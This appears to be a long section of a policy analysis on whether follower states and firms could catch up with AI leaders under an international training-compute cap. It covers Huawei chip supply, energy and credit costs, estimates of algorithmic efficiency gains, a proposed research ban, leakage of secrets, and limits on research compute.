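The domestic alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million with the power of 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor, and much of what it has used so far came from foreign stockpiles and smuggling. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output might stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling ten times as much memory as China produces would raise that share to only about 11 percent in 2028.

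Huawei's chips also do less arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's most capable chip, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and finds that the Nvidia chip performs 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. An improvement of that size takes three years at the global rate. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's chips are less of a handicap for work that depends on moving data.

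Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate what this means at one site. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the buildings could use, and then filled the buildings with the chips Huawei was selling at the time. This gave about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. (Epoch AI elsewhere gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would make the ratio nearer 18.)

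Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. The 100,000-GPU cluster in *Sovereign by necessity?* works out at $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU. One would expect the site to cost more per unit, though the two estimates may not cover quite the same things.

A ratio of 14 to 1 matters much less for training under a cap than it does in an AI race. Horinger alone, with its chips running at half their top speed, could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over nine months, with a range of five to 21 months across the confidence interval. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take it about three days. Half speed may be generous because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and the site also has other customers. Still, Huawei's output from 2026 would be enough for about 14 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, if nobody used the chips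 for anything else.

So China could reach any of the proposed ceilings despite export controls, but the controls reduce how many experiments it could run, how many users it could serve, and how quickly it could scale up if the cap ended. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

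For now, smaller states that cannot buy from Nvidia probably can't buy from Huawei either. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put its foreign sales plans aside because Chinese customers want more chips than it can make.

### Cheap electricity and expensive credit

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin 2026), uses a model of trade in computation to test whether cheap power can make up for a late start. In the model, each country's cost of producing computing services depends on its electricity, its climate and the price of hardware, and its capacity limits how much it can produce. Selling abroad adds two costs. Distance slows the service, which Lokshin treats as if part of the product were lost on the way. Buyers also demand a discount from countries whose governments or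 courts they do not trust, which Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium. The model covers 85 countries and corrects for energy subsidies, which make some of them look cheaper than they are.

Production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent across these countries. Hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost of an hour of computation, and everyone pays roughly the same for it, so even very cheap electricity saves little. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but they lose nearly all their potential exports to rich countries once Lokshin adds the sovereignty premium. Investors already seem to behave this way. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model but has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Malaysia, India and Brazil rank in the middle on cost and attract far more investment. Lokshin concludes that poorer countries are held back by a lack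 of institutional credibility, such as stable regulation, enforceable data protection and power contracts that investors believe in.

Expensive credit outweighs the savings from cheap electricity. If a local operator pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company, each GPU-hour costs it about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

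A handicap of 29 cents can be fatal for a country that wants to export computation, because customers will go elsewhere. It matters much less to a country that wants to train its own model. The extra 29 cents adds about 11 percent to the October price of an H100, or some $160,000 to a run at 10²⁴ FLOP and $160 million to one at 10²⁷. At the current rate of improvement, chips get 11 percent cheaper in about three months, and 20 percent cheaper, enough to offset the whole spread between countries, in about five. If Lokshin's numbers are right, location and credit terms barely affect when a state can afford a run at the ceiling, provided someone will lend it the money. They have much more effect on whether anyone builds large data centres there, and so on the state's capacity to run models afterwards.

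The model also assumes hardware has one world price. Export controls already make this false for China. An agreement that restricted chip sales to non-member states would make it false for them too, and their costs could then differ from everyone else's by far more than 20 percent.

### Would prices keep falling under a cap?

The 49 percent trend comes from a period when AI companies were buying every chip they could get, largely to train bigger models. A cap would remove one reason to buy them.

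In the short run, the cap should help followers. Leaders with clusters built for runs that were no longer allowed would have spare chips. They could use these for experiments or for serving customers, but some leaders would probably rent them out or sell them. A lower cap would free more chips. Rental rates can drop within weeks when sellers have unsold machines, as they did in November 2026.

The long run is harder to predict. Price-performance improves when Nvidia and its rivals design new generations of chips, which they fund from sales. If sales fell, new generations might come less often. If price-performance rose by only 20 percent a year, the price of a given amount of compute would take nearly 13 years to fall tenfold. At the 6 percent rate of 2023 and early 2024, it would take about 40 years. A follower that could afford only a tenth of a training run at the cap might then wait longer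 than most of the proposed agreements would last.

Demand might hold up anyway. The shortage of early 2026 came in large part from people using models, which a cap on training would not restrict. But if chip companies earned most of their money from use, they would have reason to design chips for use rather than training. Huawei has already built one version of its Ascend 950, with slower memory, mainly for processing users' prompts. Such chips could make answers much cheaper while reducing the price of a training run by less.

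Power and buildings also limit how far the cost of computation can fall. If hardware is 90 percent of that cost and only hardware gets ten times cheaper, the total falls about fivefold. But new chips use less energy per operation, so the actual drop should be between fivefold and tenfold.

The agreements could push prices up. The monitored facilities in the MIRI draft would add costs and leave a small entrant dependent on whoever runs them. Regulators might also limit how many chips factories make, since a cap is easier to enforce with fewer chips to track. If use kept growing, a limit on output would cause a shortage like the one in early 2026, when one-year rental prices rose by about 40 percent in four months, but new factories could not relieve it.

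At 10²⁴ FLOP, even a fivefold rise in chip prices would make little difference, because a training run that costs $1.5 million would still be cheap. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the same rise would raise the cost to more than $7 billion. A late entrant counting on cheaper chips is therefore most at risk from an agreement that combines a high cap with tight limits on chip production.

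## How much models improve at the same training budget

Once a developer trains at the ceiling, only better methods and better data can improve its next model. The worked examples so far assumed that these triple training efficiency every year, a figure from a study of models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates run from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year. Over five years, the lowest rate multiplies effective compute by about ten and the highest by about three million, so a cap might nearly freeze AI progress or slow it only a little, depending on the actual rate.

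### Where the threefold figure comes from

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. For example, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did something similar for programs that predict the next word of a text. They collected test scores for more than 400 models and kept the 231 for which they also knew the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Then they fitted one equation to these models:

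L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, or prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The fit determines the constants A, B, α and β. To allow for better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a billion parameters count for more in a 2022 model than in a 2016 one. Their estimate of progress is the pair of growth rates that best matches the scores. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to a single rate for compute.

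They tried around 90 versions of this equation and checked how well each predicted models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year that most people round up to three. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that a developer using a pre-transformer design would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The transformer therefore provided the equivalent of nearly two years of average progress. The interval for the estimate is very wide, from 3.3 to 45.7 times.

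The study leaves out post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason better, and it can't separate better algorithms from better data. It also wrongly assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

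### Newer estimates

Anson Ho, the study's first author, now thinks threefold is too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho compares the published estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year including error bars, and settles on about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Ho warns that the tenfold estimate might change from one day to the next.

Part of the difference comes from post-training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did about as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. But they use much more compute on each answer. Under a cap on training, that favours whoever owns the most chips.

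*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct measurement, which compares the compute used by models with similar scores. The estimated improvement ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement, but xAI may just have used its compute less well.

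Aaron Scher of MIRI defends the direct method in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). Scher took a dozen score levels on a composite of ten tests and, for each level, fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. One critic replied that newer models may have trained for the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more compute on each answer. The critic still expected the compute needed for one of the higher scores to fall about 13-fold in a year.

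These high figures describe how quickly developers can match an existing model's results with less compute. Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, which is how much the best model improves at the same training budget. Catch-up is probably faster, partly because a developer can distill a stronger model or have it write training data. Distillation helps a smaller training run reach a known level, but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model.

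Under a cap, a follower might improve 10-fold or 20-fold a year for a while, as long as stronger models exist and the rules allow it to learn from them. A leader that already has the best model has nobody to copy and should expect to improve more slowly. But if the cap is far below the frontier, leaders' new models will also be weaker than older ones, and leaders can learn from the older models too.

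Better data may account for much of the progress that people credit to algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. A follower could have used all of this for free, since the recipes and the text were public. But most of the newer collections are better selections from the same scrape of the web, and that selection can't be improved indefinitely.

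### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The 15-fold gain is far smaller than the 729-fold gain that a threefold yearly rate would produce over six years. One possible reason is that Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and some methods help only in larger runs.

The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which traces most past gains to two such methods. Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed recent inventions from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most inventions saved less than half the compute. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives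 the transformer an advantage of about 350 times.

Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a hypothetical series of models that all use the same modern recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63 percent a year, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, the 63 percent annual gain would disappear.

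This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate the curves by several orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues found almost no dependence on scale, with a transformer gain of 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. But their equation assumed that transformers reduce loss by the same percentage at every size, so it could hardly have detected much dependence on scale.

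Even if scale matters, a low ceiling would leave most known gains intact. MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is about 75 times the training compute at which the transformer's advantage reaches 350-fold on these estimates. A developer would lose any method that only starts to help above the ceiling. Some methods look useless or even harmful in small runs, so developers under a cap might not notice them. Leaders that had tried them in larger runs before the cap would know that they help at scale, but could use that knowledge only if the cap ended.

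### One, three and five years at the ceiling

The table applies the main estimates to a fixed compute cap. Its middle columns show how many times more compute a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with the methods available when the cap began. The last column shows when a new model trained under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would match an old one trained with 10²⁷.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to match 10²⁷ |
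|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 15 years |
| 2.1-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 9.3 | 41 | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 27 | 243 | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3 years |
| 20-fold | Scher, for catch-up | 20 | 8,000 | 3.2 million | 2.3 years |

The rate in the 20-fold row can't last long. Catch-up progress slows once new models match the best old ones, and at that rate they would match them in a little over two years, even from the lowest ceiling. The rate in the tenfold row may also be too high for a leader at the ceiling, because part of the measured gain comes from distillation and from training runs that were still growing.

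Frontier developers have been increasing training compute about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold annual gains in efficiency, this increased their effective compute about 15-fold a year. Under a fixed compute cap, only the efficiency gains remain. If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, progress would then continue at about 40 percent of its former speed. If efficiency gains also fell to 1.57-fold a year once training runs stopped growing, it would continue at about 17 percent.

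Efficiency gains will probably slow somewhat. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that efficiency in runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP improved perhaps 20-fold in total over about a decade, less than chips improved in the same time. It also warns that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, probably because of better data. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that developers could have invented half of them with at most eight H100s. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also argues that models can improve with limited compute, citing DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite hardware limits.

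Progress at the compute cap would probably be slower than tenfold and could be slower than threefold, but it is unlikely to stop. Post-training is the main uncertainty, because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses for anyone to measure a trend.

### Banning the research as well

Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute cap cannot work alone for long, because better algorithms will keep making models more capable. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. A sudden advance like the transformer would be worse, because regulators might get no warning.

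Their draft treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but allows work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may only use techniques from an approved list and need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

The draft also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. These restrictions would prevent most of the price declines that late entrants are counting on. Combined with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, they could permanently shut out a follower with $100 million.

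Suppose that when the ban begins, a leader has an unpublished technique that halves the cost of training. A follower would probably be barred from looking for it, because the search would count as prohibited research, and the leader would be forbidden to teach it. If the follower found the technique anyway and used it in a monitored run, inspectors could take the unlisted method as evidence of a violation. The follower could argue that rediscovering a technique does not advance the world toward superintelligence, but the treaty's technical body would decide, and the United States and China could each veto its decision.

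The approved list might also help the follower. MIRI expects it to cover methods from before the agreement. To use its secret technique in a run above 10²² FLOP, the leader would have to get it onto the list and let inspectors see the training code. If the list described each technique in enough detail to copy, followers could use the leader's secret and the gap would shrink at once. If it gave only names, or if the details stayed confidential, the leader would have a legal monopoly on the technique for as long as the treaty lasted. Followers may therefore care more about how the list is worded than about how high the ceiling is.

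Without such disclosure, a ban would preserve whatever gap existed on the first day. If methods had been improving tenfold a year, a follower six months behind would stay behind by a factor of 3.2, and one two years behind by a factor of 100. Public methods would limit the gap, since everyone could start from what open-weight developers have already described.

An effective ban would also change the last column of the table, because new models at 10²⁴ FLOP would not match the large old ones, however long the cap lasted. MIRI accepts this and recommends keeping new models below today's frontier as a precaution. A follower could still download open-weight models from before the agreement, but it could not train equally capable ones.

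Enforcing the ban would be hard. Scher and colleagues rely on there being few people with the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so that governments could interview them and track their jobs. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* adds that few governments try to monitor algorithmic research, because of the political and practical obstacles.

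### Lowering the ceiling instead

A regulator could lower the compute ceiling as methods improve, without restricting research. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early plan to give one international body exclusive control of advanced AI, said that its limits would have to adapt to algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would use this tool alongside their research ban. The head of their technical body could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

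The regulator would have to guess how fast methods were improving. If the ceiling falls threefold a year and methods improve tenfold, the effective compute of new models still grows about 3.3-fold a year, or about 400-fold over five years. If methods improve only 1.57-fold a year, the best legal model gets worse each year, and after five years it is about as good as a model trained with the original methods on a twenty-fifth of the original ceiling.

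Regulators would probably base cuts to the ceiling on the best results they saw, most of which would come from leaders. If the ceiling fell threefold a year and a follower's methods improved only twofold, the follower would lose ground every year, even if it always trained at the limit. But it could still study and copy others' work and hire freely, which the research ban would prevent. A follower that learns quickly from others would therefore do better under a falling ceiling than under a ban, while one that learns slowly might prefer the ban because it would stop the leader from improving.

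A falling limit also gets harder to enforce, because smaller and smaller clusters can break it. If the limit fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about a week, for around $15,000 at October 2026 rental prices. Almost anyone could then afford the largest legal training run, and the remaining differences between developers would come from what they knew and the older models they still had.

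## Who gets the improvements: secrecy, leaks and compute for experiments

Better methods favour the leaders under a cap if the leaders find them first and can keep them secret. Leaders do seem to find many of them first, but few of the methods that outsiders have since learned about stayed secret for much more than a year. The leaders' longer-lasting advantage is probably the compute they can spend looking for the next method.

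### How methods travel

Most methods spread through publication. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 17 methods from DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. That share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their colleagues. DeepSeek then described its own training in detail, so the next follower could build on it.

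Developers also struggle to keep unpublished improvements secret. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, told American senators that an algorithmic secret often amounts to a few sentences, which researchers carry in their heads when they change employer (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

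Information also spreads through rumour. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck guesses that a job inside a leading AI company would reveal about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, talks to company researchers constantly, and was thinking of information useful for safety. A ministry in a middle power without such contacts is presumably further behind.

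Several teams sometimes reach the same idea separately. According to Buck, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its amount of training data, before Google DeepMind published them.

Some secrets are also stolen. Toner cites an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage in the United States, for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its chips. In April hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American companies. A state with a capable intelligence service may therefore have a shorter diffusion lag than a small firm that obeys the law.

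### How long a secret lasts

Reasoning models are a well-documented case. By Buck's account, OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023, but it did not release its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that other laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1's release and fourteen months after the discovery, so most of the lag came from OpenAI's silence before the release. If methods improve threefold a year, a four-month lag amounts to a factor of 1.4 in effective compute and a fourteen-month lag to a factor of 3.6.

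Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

Mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, spread far more slowly, even though the basic idea was public. Google researchers published a version for language models in 2017. DeepSeek published its own in January 2024, while Meta used the older kind of design for Llama 3 that year and switched only with Llama 4 in 2025. Adoption was probably slow because such models are hard to train reliably, even with published papers to work from.

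A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need time to use it. Epoch AI supposes that a training run takes three months, which would leave the follower behind by a factor of 1.3 if progress is threefold a year. If the leaders stopped, followers would need longer than their present lag to catch up, as in Gan's model. Lifland and colleagues put China's lag behind the United States at four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

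Leaders would have more reason to be secretive under a cap, since methods would be one of the few things left to compete on. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. But each release would also reveal more to rivals than it does now. When a better model appears today, rivals can't easily tell whether compute or method explains the improvement. Under a cap, they could rule out compute, and Epoch AI thinks that just learning that something is possible can prompt others to try to replicate it.

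A treaty could also end the secrecy. Lifland and colleagues favour making all AI research public during an international slowdown, which would reduce the lag to the time a follower needs to read, test and train. This would be an unusually large benefit to late entrants, and leaders would surely resist it. They could cite Toner, who argued in testimony that the information governments most need, such as test results and the goals developers train models to pursue, overlaps very little with trade secrets. If so, inspectors could do their work without requiring leaders to reveal their methods.

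### The compute that a cap sets free

Before the final training run, a developer spends a long time trying out ideas on smaller models, generating synthetic data and training models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that goes to this work at three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they took R&D spending from the documents the firms filed before listing in Hong Kong and priced the final runs with the rental formula given above. For OpenAI they used an earlier estimate based on press reports.

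| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, the share drops to about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending, and experiments account for a smaller share of the operations chips perform because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

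Even so, a ceiling on single runs would not restrict roughly nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute, and it might free some of the remaining tenth for more research. OpenAI has already chosen to do something similar. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while the company's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

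Followers might skip much of the search, since they can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu draw no conclusions from three companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to R&D, so a leader with a million H100s for research is a reasonable assumption. The table compares this leader with a follower that has 10,000, assuming all chips run at half their top speed.

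| Ceiling | Full-size runs a year, leader | Full-size runs a year, follower |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16 | one every six years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 16 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16,000 | 160 |

The leader could train many versions of a model just under the ceiling, each with different data or a different recipe, and release the best. It could have its existing models write and check training text, which takes a lot of compute that a ceiling might not count. Epoch AI points out that frontier developers tend to stick to proven recipes because a failed giant run costs so much, while poorer laboratories try risky methods that save compute. With sixteen attempts a year, the leader could take such risks too.

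The ratio between the two columns is 100 in every row, but the follower can run far more full-size tests under a low cap. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a single full-size test would use up years of its capacity. At 10²⁴, it can run three a week. The benefits of some methods only show up in large runs, so a low cap lets the follower find out for itself what works at the largest permitted scale instead of guessing from small trials.

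### How much compute discovery needs

Barnett's survey supports an optimistic view of followers' chances. For each of 36 methods, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and a single H100 at half speed could now repeat them in under a day. Nine of the methods needed almost no operations because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though testing some of them required many chips at once.

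Barnett then asked which methods could still have been developed under various limits on a researcher's total operations or hardware. Half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Half could also have been developed on eight H100s, which would cost about $190,000 a year to rent at the October 2026 transaction price. These limits are much stricter than a ceiling on single runs because they cover all of a researcher's experiments together. He infers from this that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

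However, the compute used to develop a new method grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine methods that needed almost none. That is much faster than chips got cheaper. On that trend, the typical new method in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The follower with 10,000 chips could still run over a hundred such projects a year. Part of the growth may have happened only because researchers use whatever compute they have.

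Barnett gives reasons to distrust the optimistic reading. Papers describe successful experiments but often omit the failures and the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. The survey also leaves out post-training and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. So it covers methods that followers could have copied anyway, but not the secret ones they would have to find themselves.

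Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, came at the question through economics. They asked whether a laboratory short of compute can make up for it with more research labour. Their formula for research effort F is a standard one,

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one replaces the other. Above 1, they are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and at zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute to match.

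Suppose a follower has as many researchers as the leader, equally good, but a tenth of the compute. With γ set at one half for illustration, the follower's research effort is 46 percent of the leader's if σ is 2.58, 32 percent if σ is 1, and 10 percent if σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If firms buy the cheapest mix of compute and staff, the ratio of compute to staff should rise when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and σ measures how strongly. The estimate was 2.58, which suggested that compute and labour were good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then considered the theory that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, and replaced compute (K) with the number of such experiments a firm could afford. This changed the estimate to −0.10, which is impossible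 in the model but not statistically different from zero. Compute gets cheaper every year, but a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive, so the estimate depends on which of the two a laboratory needs.

They don't choose between the results, and the data would hardly allow it. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute cost about nine times as much as the final training runs, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. (Cheryl Wu is an author of both papers.) Assuming the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio never changed. If it did change, both estimates could be off, the second more so, because a fixed ratio implies that every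 firm could always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

The first estimate fits Barnett's view that discovery takes little compute, and the second fits the evidence that some methods prove useful only at scale. Other recent work doesn't settle the matter. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves it out.

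A σ near zero looks worse for followers today than a σ of 2.58, but under a cap it is better for them, at least until AI systems do enough of the research that chips can stand in for researchers. Without a cap, frontier models keep growing, so frontier-sized experiments get more expensive and laboratories short of compute fall behind. Under a fixed cap, full-size experiments get cheaper as chips improve. If σ is near zero, extra experiments add nothing once every researcher has enough of them, so a follower that reaches that point loses nothing by having fewer chips than the leader. If σ is 2.58, the leader's extra chips keep helping.

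*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a rough estimate that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. By the same rule, the leader with 100 times the research compute would make discoveries about ten times as fast, although followers could copy many of them.

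### Limiting research compute as well

If leaders keep their advantage through experiments, the obvious remedy is to limit experiments too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, propose a way to do this. Their aim is to slow AI down, not to help anyone catch up. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the shares. The company would then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse.

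In their illustration, capabilities work falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Capabilities work includes final runs, experiments, synthetic data and the AI agents that help with any of these, so it covers nearly everything that a ceiling on single runs leaves unrestricted. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this most likely isn't enough and want governments to use the year to agree on something stronger.

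A percentage limit would not change the relative gap between companies, however, because it cuts everyone in proportion. The table applies the illustrative shares to Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and to an imaginary newcomer with 50,000 chips. The last row replaces the percentage with the same absolute limit for all three.

| Rule | OpenAI | SpaceXAI | Newcomer | OpenAI ÷ newcomer |
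|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 66% on capabilities | 1,150,000 | 406,000 | 33,000 | 35 |
| At most 20% on capabilities | 349,000 | 123,000 | 10,000 | 35 |
| At most 50,000 H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 50,000 | 33,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 1.5 |

By the square-root rule, a ratio of 35 makes OpenAI's research about six times as fast as the newcomer's, with or without the 20 percent limit. In practice, a percentage limit may well hurt the newcomer. A firm without customers might now put 90 percent of its chips into research, which would reduce the ratio to about 26. A 20 percent limit would raise it back to 35 and leave the firm with 40,000 chips and no customers to use them. The earlier scheme by Lifland and colleagues would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving the newcomer 2,500 chips for everything else. Larsen and Dean include an appendix on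 applying their rules only to frontier companies, which would exempt the newcomer and lower the ratio to about 11.

An absolute limit on research compute works like a cap on training compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, proposes a hard cap on each company's total R&D compute, a progressive tax below it, and a cap on single runs as a backstop. The tax would narrow the gap a little further, since the heaviest users would pay the highest rate. The level of the limit matters as much as its form. If it were 500,000 chips, the newcomer with 50,000 would still have a tenth of the leader's research compute. With a flat budget, it would need 5.6 years to catch up, the same as for a tenfold gap in training compute.

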